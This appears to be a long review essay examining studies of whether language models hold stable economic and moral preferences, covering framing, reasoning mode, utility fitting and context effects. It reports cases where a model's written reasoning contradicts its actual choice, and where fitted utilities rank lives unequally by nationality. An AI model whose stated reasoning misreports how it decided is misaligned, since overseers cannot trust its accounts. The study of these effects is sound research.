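If models became consistent by learning textbook economics, more advanced models should make more textbook choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models made fewer textbook choices on questions about preferences. They gave 16 questions, mostly classics from psychology, to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, and asked each question 100 times. Six questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, such as whether a model neglects sample size.

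One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both parts in every run.

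Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, the trend was toward rational answers instead. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more rational. Memorization of published studies could also explain this pattern, although they don't test this. Papers about a belief question usually explain the right answer, while papers about a preference question report what most people chose. A model that had memorized more of these papers would give more rational answers to belief questions and more human-like answers to preference questions.

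But recall is unlikely to fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared in two tasks where there was little to recall. In one, models looked at price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest. Visually striking price movements, which also influence people, generally influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones. In the other, models forecast the next values of randomly generated series, and the larger models were more accurate at short range.

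Horton and colleagues also found a human-like bias, but it did not increase with every release. They asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and varied which option they presented as the status quo. The status quo label multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less biased than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

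These biases are evidence against the idea that models imitate the rational agent of textbooks by default. They are less of a problem for the broader idea that models imitate whatever is in their training text, since that text also describes many ordinary human choices. But the broader idea can explain rational and human-like answers equally well, so it predicts very little unless someone can say in advance which kind of text a question will evoke.

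Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models more rational by telling them to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility. Such a reminder should help if a model has already learned the right formula but does not use it. The instruction raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs.

On three of the preference questions, longer instructions that gave a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Instructions that summarized prospect theory, which describes how people depart from expected utility, lowered rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20, even though they said to avoid the mistakes described.

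Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Imitation seems at least as plausible an explanation for the effect of the prospect theory summary, since the models moved towards the behaviour the prompt described.

The failure of the four-step procedure is weaker evidence against formulas than it looks. The standard answer template put the choice first, followed by an explanation of under 50 words. If the researchers kept that template, the models had to choose before they could work through the steps.

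### Formulas in reasoning mode

Reasoning mode removes that obstacle, because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms, with and without reasoning mode. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy all four axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options. The researchers also checked that its answer stayed the same when they swapped the order.
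- **Transitivity:** its preferences never form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one it prefers.

Models with reasoning mode satisfied the axioms more often, across several model families. But some tests measured arithmetic more than preference. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain. One independence question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money will choose the $30 gamble. Passing such a test shows that a model can pursue a goal the researchers gave it. The completeness and transitivity tests did not always state a goal, and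 some asked about moral choices, so they reveal more about the model's own preferences.

The models' choices without a stated goal are better evidence that they use a formula. Reasoning models usually maximised expected value. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, switched from a certain amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. Its fitted curvature was about 1, compared with 0.488 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Chen and colleagues' risk task, an agent that maximised expected value would put all 100 points into the better asset.

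The written reasoning also contains textbook ideas, though the model does not always use them well. In one example, the slightly larger Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It brought up the time value of money and used a realistic interest rate to calculate that $100 would grow to only $100.05 overnight, so waiting was better. It then wrote that the question gave no interest rate and might be "testing the concept that receiving money sooner is better". Its final answer was that it was indifferent.

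In another example, the model had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that an AI has no personal preferences, tried to guess what the user was testing and concluded that it should say it was indifferent. It then chose the $30. A formula for maximising money gives the same answer, but that answer contradicts the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning is not a reliable guide to how the model chose.

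Qwen3-4B was less orderly when the question left out something a formula would need. It preferred known odds to unknown odds almost every time. It also accepted a smaller premium for waiting longer, although Qwen3-8B mostly showed the normal pattern. It priced the same object lower as a seller than as a buyer, while people usually do the reverse. No standard formula predicts the model's pricing. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to offer fair prices.

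Reasoning mode could raise consistency by supplying a formula, or by giving the model room to convert units and compare the options. Better comprehension alone would make the model's existing trade-off steadier, so a model that tended to split its points 80–20 would do so in every format. A formula could change the trade-off itself, for example to 100–0. Tak and colleagues estimated utility functions only for reasoning models, because the others broke the axioms too often, so their estimates cannot show whether reasoning changed the trade-off.

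Maximising expected value is only Qwen3-4B's default, even in reasoning mode. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

### Whether a learned rule can be a preference

The main reply to the learned-economics account is that a learned rule may be how a preference works. Nearly everything a language model does comes from training, so having learned a rule does not by itself mean that the model lacks preferences. Most of Halevy and Mayraz's human subjects also used rules, which hardly shows that they had no preferences about money.

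This reply is right about learning, but it doesn't establish what the rule responds to. If the proportional split expresses a preference for √*x* + √*y*, the model should still choose (225, 25) when the price statement is reversed, which means putting 75 points into the first good even though its number is now the smaller one. A rule that responds only to the numbers in the prompt will produce (75, 75) instead.

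GPT-3.5 Turbo did neither reliably. When the prices were reversed, its choices mostly stopped reflecting what its points would buy, so a stable preference over outcomes describes it poorly. It may have had such a preference and misread the prices, since it gave its real allocations without showing any working, but misreading cannot explain why it chose (40, 10) over (72, 2) when no prices were involved.

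The reply is stronger for newer models. A model that maximises expected value and converts the numbers correctly in any wording would make the same choices between gambles in every format. It would be odd to deny that such a model prefers more money just because it learned the formula from a textbook. Numerical rules also explain less when there is no sum to divide, as with the consistent moral choices in Seror's study.

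## The case that models have stable preferences

In the stable-preference account, a preference is a disposition to choose. An agent prefers tea to coffee if it would pick tea whenever it could have either, no matter when or how the choice is offered. This definition doesn't require feelings or a particular origin, so a preference that a model learned from its training text still counts.

If a preference is a disposition to choose, a model doesn't need to be conscious or enjoy anything to have one. But a disposition also covers choices the model hasn't been offered yet, so even a perfectly consistent record of past choices is not enough to show that it has one. If models have stable preferences, their choices should also be consistent outside economics exercises and when the options are new.

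Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the broadest claim of this kind, arguing that language models have developed coherent value systems that go beyond "parroting" their training data. They allow that the values come from training. Larger models' preferences resemble one another more closely, and they suggest this is because the models' training text overlaps. They emphasize that the preferences form a single structure, which unrelated biases would not do. They also think budget tasks cover too narrow a set of choices to show this.

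### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to get the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones.

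They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the agent chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

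These utilities predicted choices better for larger models. They would predict choices badly if a model's preferences often formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell as models scored higher on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it was below 1% for the largest. An agent that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

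The results on gambles are harder to explain by numerical rules. According to expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to this, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities they assigned to individual candidates winning, and no number in the prompt could have produced that match.

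Besides offering choices between "A" and "B", Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that some preferences persist when the format changes, since a random pick from a long list would rarely match. However, up to 40% of the answers were not the supposed favourite.

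Some of the preferences are not what an economics textbook would teach. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When it chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its discount rate was higher for short delays than for long ones, as people's rates tend to be, whereas the standard textbook model uses a constant rate. Both findings count against the idea that models imitate the rational agent of economics.

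GPT-4o's ranking of people by country and its pattern of discounting support the stable-preference account less than they first appear to. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked outright, so the ranking depends on how the question is put. An agent that discounts as GPT-4o does may plan to wait for a larger, later sum, then switch to the smaller one as its date approaches.

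Mazeika and colleagues also average each model's choices over both orders of the options, which removes one kind of instability before they measure coherence. A model that always answers "A" comes out as choosing each outcome 50% of the time, so it looks indifferent even though it reverses its choice whenever the options swap places. The low rate of cycles therefore describes what remains of a model's choices after order effects cancel out.

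Mazeika and colleagues trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The predictors worked better on larger models and approached the accuracy of the utilities fitted to choices. So the models contain, in a simple form, the information needed to rank outcomes, although this does not prove that they use it when they choose.

### GARP on moral questions

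*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied GARP to moral opinions, which are unlike any textbook budget exercise. The study asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if this significantly benefits society. Another was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many.

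In the first round, a model could give any ratings. In each of the other 160 rounds, it had to choose from a list of 100 sets of ratings that all satisfied a kind of budget. In some rounds, for example, twice the first rating plus the other four ratings had to equal 12. To agree one point more with the first statement, a model then had to give up a total of two points of agreement with the other four statements.

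Shoppers normally want more of every good, but someone answering a survey may have an ideal rating in the middle of the scale. Seror therefore measured some ratings upwards from 0 and others downwards from 5, using all 32 combinations of directions with five sets of prices for each. This produced many overlapping budgets, which gave a model many chances to contradict itself.

No model fully satisfied GARP. Seror drew the 100 options at random, so, as with Chen and colleagues' lists, the option that a perfect utility maximiser wanted might have been missing. Seror therefore used a variant of Cherchye and colleagues' test, comparing each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated respondents who picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random respondents scored at least as high.

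Two models passed at the 1% level: Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five more passed at the 5% level and two at the 10% level. The test could not distinguish the other 30 from random choosers even at the 10% level.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, which is more than luck would explain. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been about 0.3%, assuming the results were independent. So some of the models very probably had a pattern to their choices. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on size, since the seven include Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while Mistral Large passed only at the 10% level.

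The pattern was also only loosely consistent. The lowest CCEI among the seven models was 0.333, meaning that model's choices are consistent only if we ignore any comparison with an alternative that would have cost more than a third of the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged at least 0.997 on ordinary budget tasks, but that comparison is unfair to the models in Seror's study, whose tasks had missing options and more rounds.

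A model could also pass the test by always picking the option closest to the middle of the scales. It would look like a utility maximiser, though it might only be following a habit of giving moderate answers to surveys. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal ratings all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. The midpoint of all five scales would cost 15 in every round, just beyond the budget of 12. Random answers would also tend to produce estimates near the middle, because the design treats the two ends of each scale alike.

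Llama 3.2 1B's ratings were especially hard to interpret. It gave 0 to every statement in the unrestricted round, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that self-censorship might explain this. He does not claim that the passing models understand morality, and accepts that their consistency could be "surface-level mimicry of moral discourse". The results show that a few models did not answer at random, which is much weaker than showing that they have stable moral preferences.

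### Reading utilities from a model's scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster took more precise measurements in a setting closer to a textbook. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

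A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a numerical score, then usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If *u*_A and *u*_B are the scores for the two letters and τ is the temperature, then

probability of A / probability of B = exp((*u*_A − *u*_B) / τ)

Economists use the same formula for an agent that chooses whichever option has the higher utility after random noise is added. Buchanan and Foster therefore interpret the gap between the two scores as a difference in utility. At a temperature of 1, if A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of the seven open models directly, but for the five proprietary models they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

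The formula gives scores for any question with a one-letter answer, including a spelling quiz, so the scores alone are not evidence of preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested whether the scores behave as utilities should.

- **Monotonicity:** if one portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk than another, the model should be more likely to choose it. All twelve models did this every time.
- **Continuity:** as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model should pass through a point of indifference. All twelve had perfect scores here too.
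- **Transitivity:** when two comparisons implied the answer to a third, eleven models gave that answer at least 95.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85.7% of the time, although the written summary of the results gives 95.7% as the lowest score. Coin tosses would score 50%.

Monotonicity is an easy test, because a model only has to treat high returns as good and high risk as bad. The harder question is how a model balances the two when the portfolio with the better return is also riskier. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

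μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the degree of risk aversion. It accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps. In the table below, the columns for identical options and an extra option report two further tests, in which 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Extra option | Risk aversion (β) |
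|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
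| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |

Every model was risk-averse, and the most cautious had a β almost four times that of the least cautious. Differences in β can change which portfolio a model would choose. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while another has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. With GPT-4o's β, the first has a utility of 3 and the second about 4.1, so the safer portfolio is preferred. With GPT-4o mini's β, the first has a utility of 6 and the second 4.5, so the riskier one is preferred. Buchanan and Foster emphasise the differences between developers, but two models from the same developer can also differ.

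Weighing returns against risk is standard textbook finance, so learned economics can explain why models do it. It explains less well how much weight, β, each model gives to risk, because a textbook may provide the utility function but the investor chooses β. If a model's β stayed the same however the question was worded, it would be reasonable to call it the model's own preference, even though Buchanan and Foster could train a different value into a model.

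Changing the wording of the task affected some models' risk aversion much more than others'. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings on the open models, one of them a compact list of the same numbers. Gemma 4's risk-aversion parameter, β, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact list, a change from cautious to almost indifferent to risk. Ministral 3 was the most risk-averse open model in the original wording but ranked fourth of seven with the compact list. Gemma 4 is therefore a much better candidate for a stable attitude to risk than Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3.

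### The effects of position and a third option

Buchanan and Foster also offered models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model whose choices depended only on the contents would pick each letter half the time. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on this test, where 0 means always choosing the same letter. Favoring one letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects other choices.

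Researchers tested an open model for position bias by swapping the order of the options and counting how often it chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of cases when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the fitted utility function rated the two portfolios about equally.

An agent with a genuine ranking could behave like this if it had a mild habit of favouring one position, because the habit would decide its choice only when it valued two options almost equally. The results fit that description fairly well. Still, position decided about one in seven of the trade-offs between return and risk, which are the choices that reveal an attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated β after correcting for position, so their figures describe the models' average attitude over both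 orders.

Adding a third portfolio had a larger effect. The new portfolio was worse than both others, so it should not have changed the odds of choosing one of them over the other. The highest score, 0.920, corresponds to a change of about 17% in those odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change.

Even a change that large might not affect the final choice. Odds of 1,000 to 1 would fall to about 67 to 1, and the model would still almost always choose the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable, but that the strength of those preferences is not. Unstable strength is a smaller failure than a reversed order, but it is a problem for a method that treats the gap between two scores as a measure of utility.

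When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before answering, the estimated effect of position grew in all four and changed direction in one. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two, and none came close to the risk-neutral behaviour that Tak and colleagues usually found in reasoning mode. The two results may not conflict, since telling a small model to explain itself is different from using a model trained to reason.

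An odd choice can also come from a lack of ability rather than an odd preference. Fish and colleagues (2025) designed the trade-off tests in *EconEvals* to separate the two. In one, a model assigns tasks to workers and has to balance efficiency against equal pay. One score describes the balance the model strikes, and another describes how reliably it does so. A third measures how well the model performs the same task with a single clear goal. If the third score is low, the first may reflect the model's competence more than its values. The perfect monotonicity scores on portfolios help in a similar way, because they show that the models could at least recognise a better portfolio.

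### Testing whether better outcomes win more often

A fitted utility function summarises the choices a model has made, and it is fairly easy to find one. Any ranking without cycles counts as coherent, however arbitrary. In Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes, for example, nothing determines whether a parrot should rank above or below property rights for AIs. Predicting other choices among the same outcomes is a stronger test, but it doesn't show what the model would do if one of the outcomes changed.

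A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally still prefer that outcome after it is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, identified the feature that made each one attractive or unattractive, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones. For instance, versions of an outcome about owning a generator could range from a poor generator to an excellent one.

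After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, 10 times with the options in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven versions beat one particular outcome. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

The ladders test more than a fitted utility function does because they fix part of the ranking in advance. A model that prefers step 5 to step 4, and step 4 to some other outcome, should also prefer step 5 to that outcome. GPT-5.4 chose the better step in at least 99% of direct comparisons, with or without reasoning, so it clearly recognised the order of the steps. But when it compared the steps with outside outcomes, only 41.3% of its curves were fully ordered without reasoning, and 58.6% with it.

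| Model | Fully ordered, no reasoning | Fully ordered, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

A single different answer out of 20 lowers a score by five percentage points, which is enough to make an otherwise steadily rising curve fail the test. Seven different scores in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average, so GPT-5.4's choices were far from random.

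But flat curves also pass the test. If an outside outcome is so attractive that a model always chooses it, all seven steps score zero and the curve passes. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% at every step, so it would pass on all 3,000 curves without having any preference about the outcomes.

The rising-trend columns give the share of curves in which better versions won more often by a statistically significant margin, even if the curve dipped at some point. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, 77.2% of curves had a rising trend and 58.7% had a dip, so at least 35.9% had both. Those curves look more like a noisy preference than no preference.

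Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning makes models more coherent, but some of the apparent improvement may come from curves becoming flatter. In the same columns, reasoning raised the share of fully ordered curves for all four models in the table, but it lowered the share with a rising trend. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of fully ordered curves of the 16 model configurations and the lowest share with a rising trend.

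Ajayi and colleagues also ran a test that allows for dips. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Including each version's step in this model significantly improved the predictions for about 95% of the ladders. So the language models' choices generalise to better and worse versions of an outcome, but not reliably enough to keep all seven in order.

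The results are a problem for the claim that coherence rises with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini had more fully ordered curves than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Flat curves can't explain this, because Mini also had more curves with a rising trend. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small ones more coherent. Three sizes of one model are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models, but they show that a more capable model is not always more coherent.

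Some steps in the ladders may have changed more than the intended feature. Ajayi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check for this in the 146 ladders they started with. Nine clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed two further checks on the order of the steps. A dip between two steps would still be an inconsistency if the model ranks those steps correctly when it compares them directly, because the model's own choices would then contradict each other.

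Ajayi and colleagues suspect that the incoherence comes from the training text. When the models answered without reasoning, an average of 38% of their curves were fully ordered for personal freedom and 40% for religion, subjects on which people disagree, compared with 68% for life and species, on which people disagree less. If models absorb conflicting opinions from the text, their choices on disputed subjects should conflict too. This explanation would favour a broad version of the learned account, in which models learn values as well as economics from that text. But the comparison uses only three ladders about personal freedom, one about religion and four about life and species, so a few awkwardly written outcomes could have produced the difference.

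## Whether changed answers show no preference, several preferences or a misunderstanding

Suppose a model chooses the bundle (225, 25) when a prompt states rates of return, but chooses (75, 75) from the same budget when the prompt states prices. At least four explanations could account for this change, and each leads to further predictions about the model's behavior.

The model may have no preference between the bundles, in which case its answer comes from something else in the prompt, such as the size of a number or the position of an option. Improving one bundle should then make little difference to its answer, and the model should often say "neither" if allowed to.

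A nearly indifferent model has a preference so weak that a small change in how the question is asked can reverse it. Its answers should change only when the options are close in value, and adding a few units to one bundle should be enough to make it choose that bundle in both formats.

A model whose answers change between contexts may also have a different preference in each one. If so, its choices should be consistent within each context, and the difference between contexts should recur when the test is repeated and carry over to new questions.

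A model's answer may also change because it misread one of the prompts, even though its preference stayed the same. If so, similar changes of wording should cause wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, and the model's choices should stop changing when the prompt spells out what each option yields.

The stable-preference account is consistent with near-indifference and with mistakes, because both leave the model's ranking intact, but not with a general absence of preference. If preferences depend on context, only a weaker version of the account can be true, in which the model has a separate ranking for each context.

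### Changes that alter the options

All of this applies only if the options are the same, and in some studies they are not. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models specific dilemmas and counted how often the choices followed the same principle. The rates of endorsing and following a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

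Gu and colleagues conclude that minor changes to a prompt can often flip a choice, but the examples they print change more than the format. The general question asked about swerving a car into one pedestrian to save five, and GPT-4.1 would do it. It would not swerve into two, but two deaths are a different outcome from one. In another example, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when told it was Peter, and the higher earner when told it was Kate. That may reveal a stereotype, but the two choices were made for different people. An agent with fixed preferences could give all of these answers, so the 37-point gap is not a rate of invariance failures.

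GPT-4.1 justified Kate's choice by the couple's compatibility and did not mention gender, so here too the stated reason doesn't explain the choice.

Paraphrasing a question can change its meaning. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a language model write 50 versions of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" In one version, the question was which name the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly gave the name that came first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer to that question.

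### Weak preferences and forced choices

Most preference tests force a model to pick an option, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

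They then dropped the neutral comparisons and ranked the values using the rest. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and the model's forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for the ranking made when the model had to pick a value every time. If the model had firm preferences even where it answered neutrally, dropping those comparisons should have removed useful information. The improvement suggests that many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary.

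A neutral answer may also come from a habit of not taking sides, which developers can train into a model. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their analysis because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, but it did make choices in specific situations. "It depends" can also be a good answer when the question is whether privacy matters more than truthfulness.

Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This should help a model that has a settled ranking but fails to apply it. The effect was inconsistent, and the Claude models followed their rankings less closely than before.

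Wording clearly affects models' choices when nothing is at stake. Blumer and colleagues used 50 wordings to ask five models to choose between pairs of numbers, first names and invented cities. The models had reproducible tastes even in these choices, picking the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time. But the strength of such tastes varied between wordings by more than chance would explain, and some wordings reversed them. The effect of wording was generally largest for numbers, where there is the least reason to prefer either option.

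The changes followed a pattern, however. A wording that favoured the first-listed name also tended to favour the first-listed city. Both an absence of preference and near-indifference can explain this, because either would let a cue in the prompt determine the choice. Improving one option helps to distinguish these explanations, and on nearly all of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, a version's quality helped to predict the choices. So an absence of preference can't be the general explanation for the models they tested.

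### Misreading the question

Wording can also change answers that have nothing to do with preference. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that wording pushed models towards particular wrong answers in simple numerical comparisons, where the right answer was "more", "less" or "equal". *FramingQA* (2026) tested models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics that contained presuppositions, and describes models reasoning from false presuppositions. A model that makes such errors could also make them when choosing between bundles.

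Reasoning should reduce mistakes, and for gambles it also seems to reduce the effect of wording. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. Comparisons between paired open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference. As with Tak and colleagues' results, the reasoning models' consistency could come from better comprehension or a learned formula.

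In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models access to more information about a choice. Their scenarios followed a classic problem in which one option saves 200 of 600 people for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Describing the first option as 400 certain deaths made all six models less likely to choose it, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The models could then read cards about the options, and some cards restated the outcomes as both gains and losses.

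With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4. But most of the cards also contained new reasons to prefer the safe option. GPT-4.1 already chose that option every time under the gain wording, so these reasons could only narrow the gap. GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 points to 66, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain its answers.

### The same question in a news article or a vlog

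Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, separated wording from context more cleanly. They asked five models to choose between countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. The models answered either with no stated context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For each trait, the researchers tested statistically whether choices across all 105 pairs of 15 countries differed between two contexts.

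They also tried paraphrases and different temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Tests | Significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Context | 60 | 22 | 37% |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results in 30 tests, and would produce three or more about 19% of the time if the tests were independent. These results are therefore compatible with paraphrase having no effect. That is good evidence for stability, though the test used only the roughly 80% of decisions that stayed the same when the options swapped places.

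Context affected the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant results in 33 of 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. If the changes came mainly from poor comprehension, Llama, the weaker model, should have changed more.

The models probably made some mistakes, since context also changed their answers about life expectancy, but mistakes seem to explain only a small part of the changes. Between contexts, the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries moved by 0.4 places on the two factual traits and by 1.9 places on the four subjective ones. All five models also leaned towards the Global South in vlogs and towards the Global North when the prompt gave no context, which random tie-breaking would not produce.

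Trhlik and colleagues then repeated a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in the school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts.

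The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and random error alone would make them differ to some extent. Ratios also become unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero. Measuring against the value of $1 million avoids much of that problem, but the relative value of saving a life still varied by a median factor of 1.84.

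These results could reflect a different preference in each context, or a single stable preference for suiting the work to its reader. A ghostwriter adapts an argument to its readers without changing their own views, and a model writing a Reddit post may likewise choose whatever suits such a post. Changing the context also does more than change the format, because the model's choice now determines what goes into a particular piece of writing. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

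### Several orderings in one model

Models can be inconsistent even when the prompt stays the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated every comparison with four wordings and with the items in both orders.

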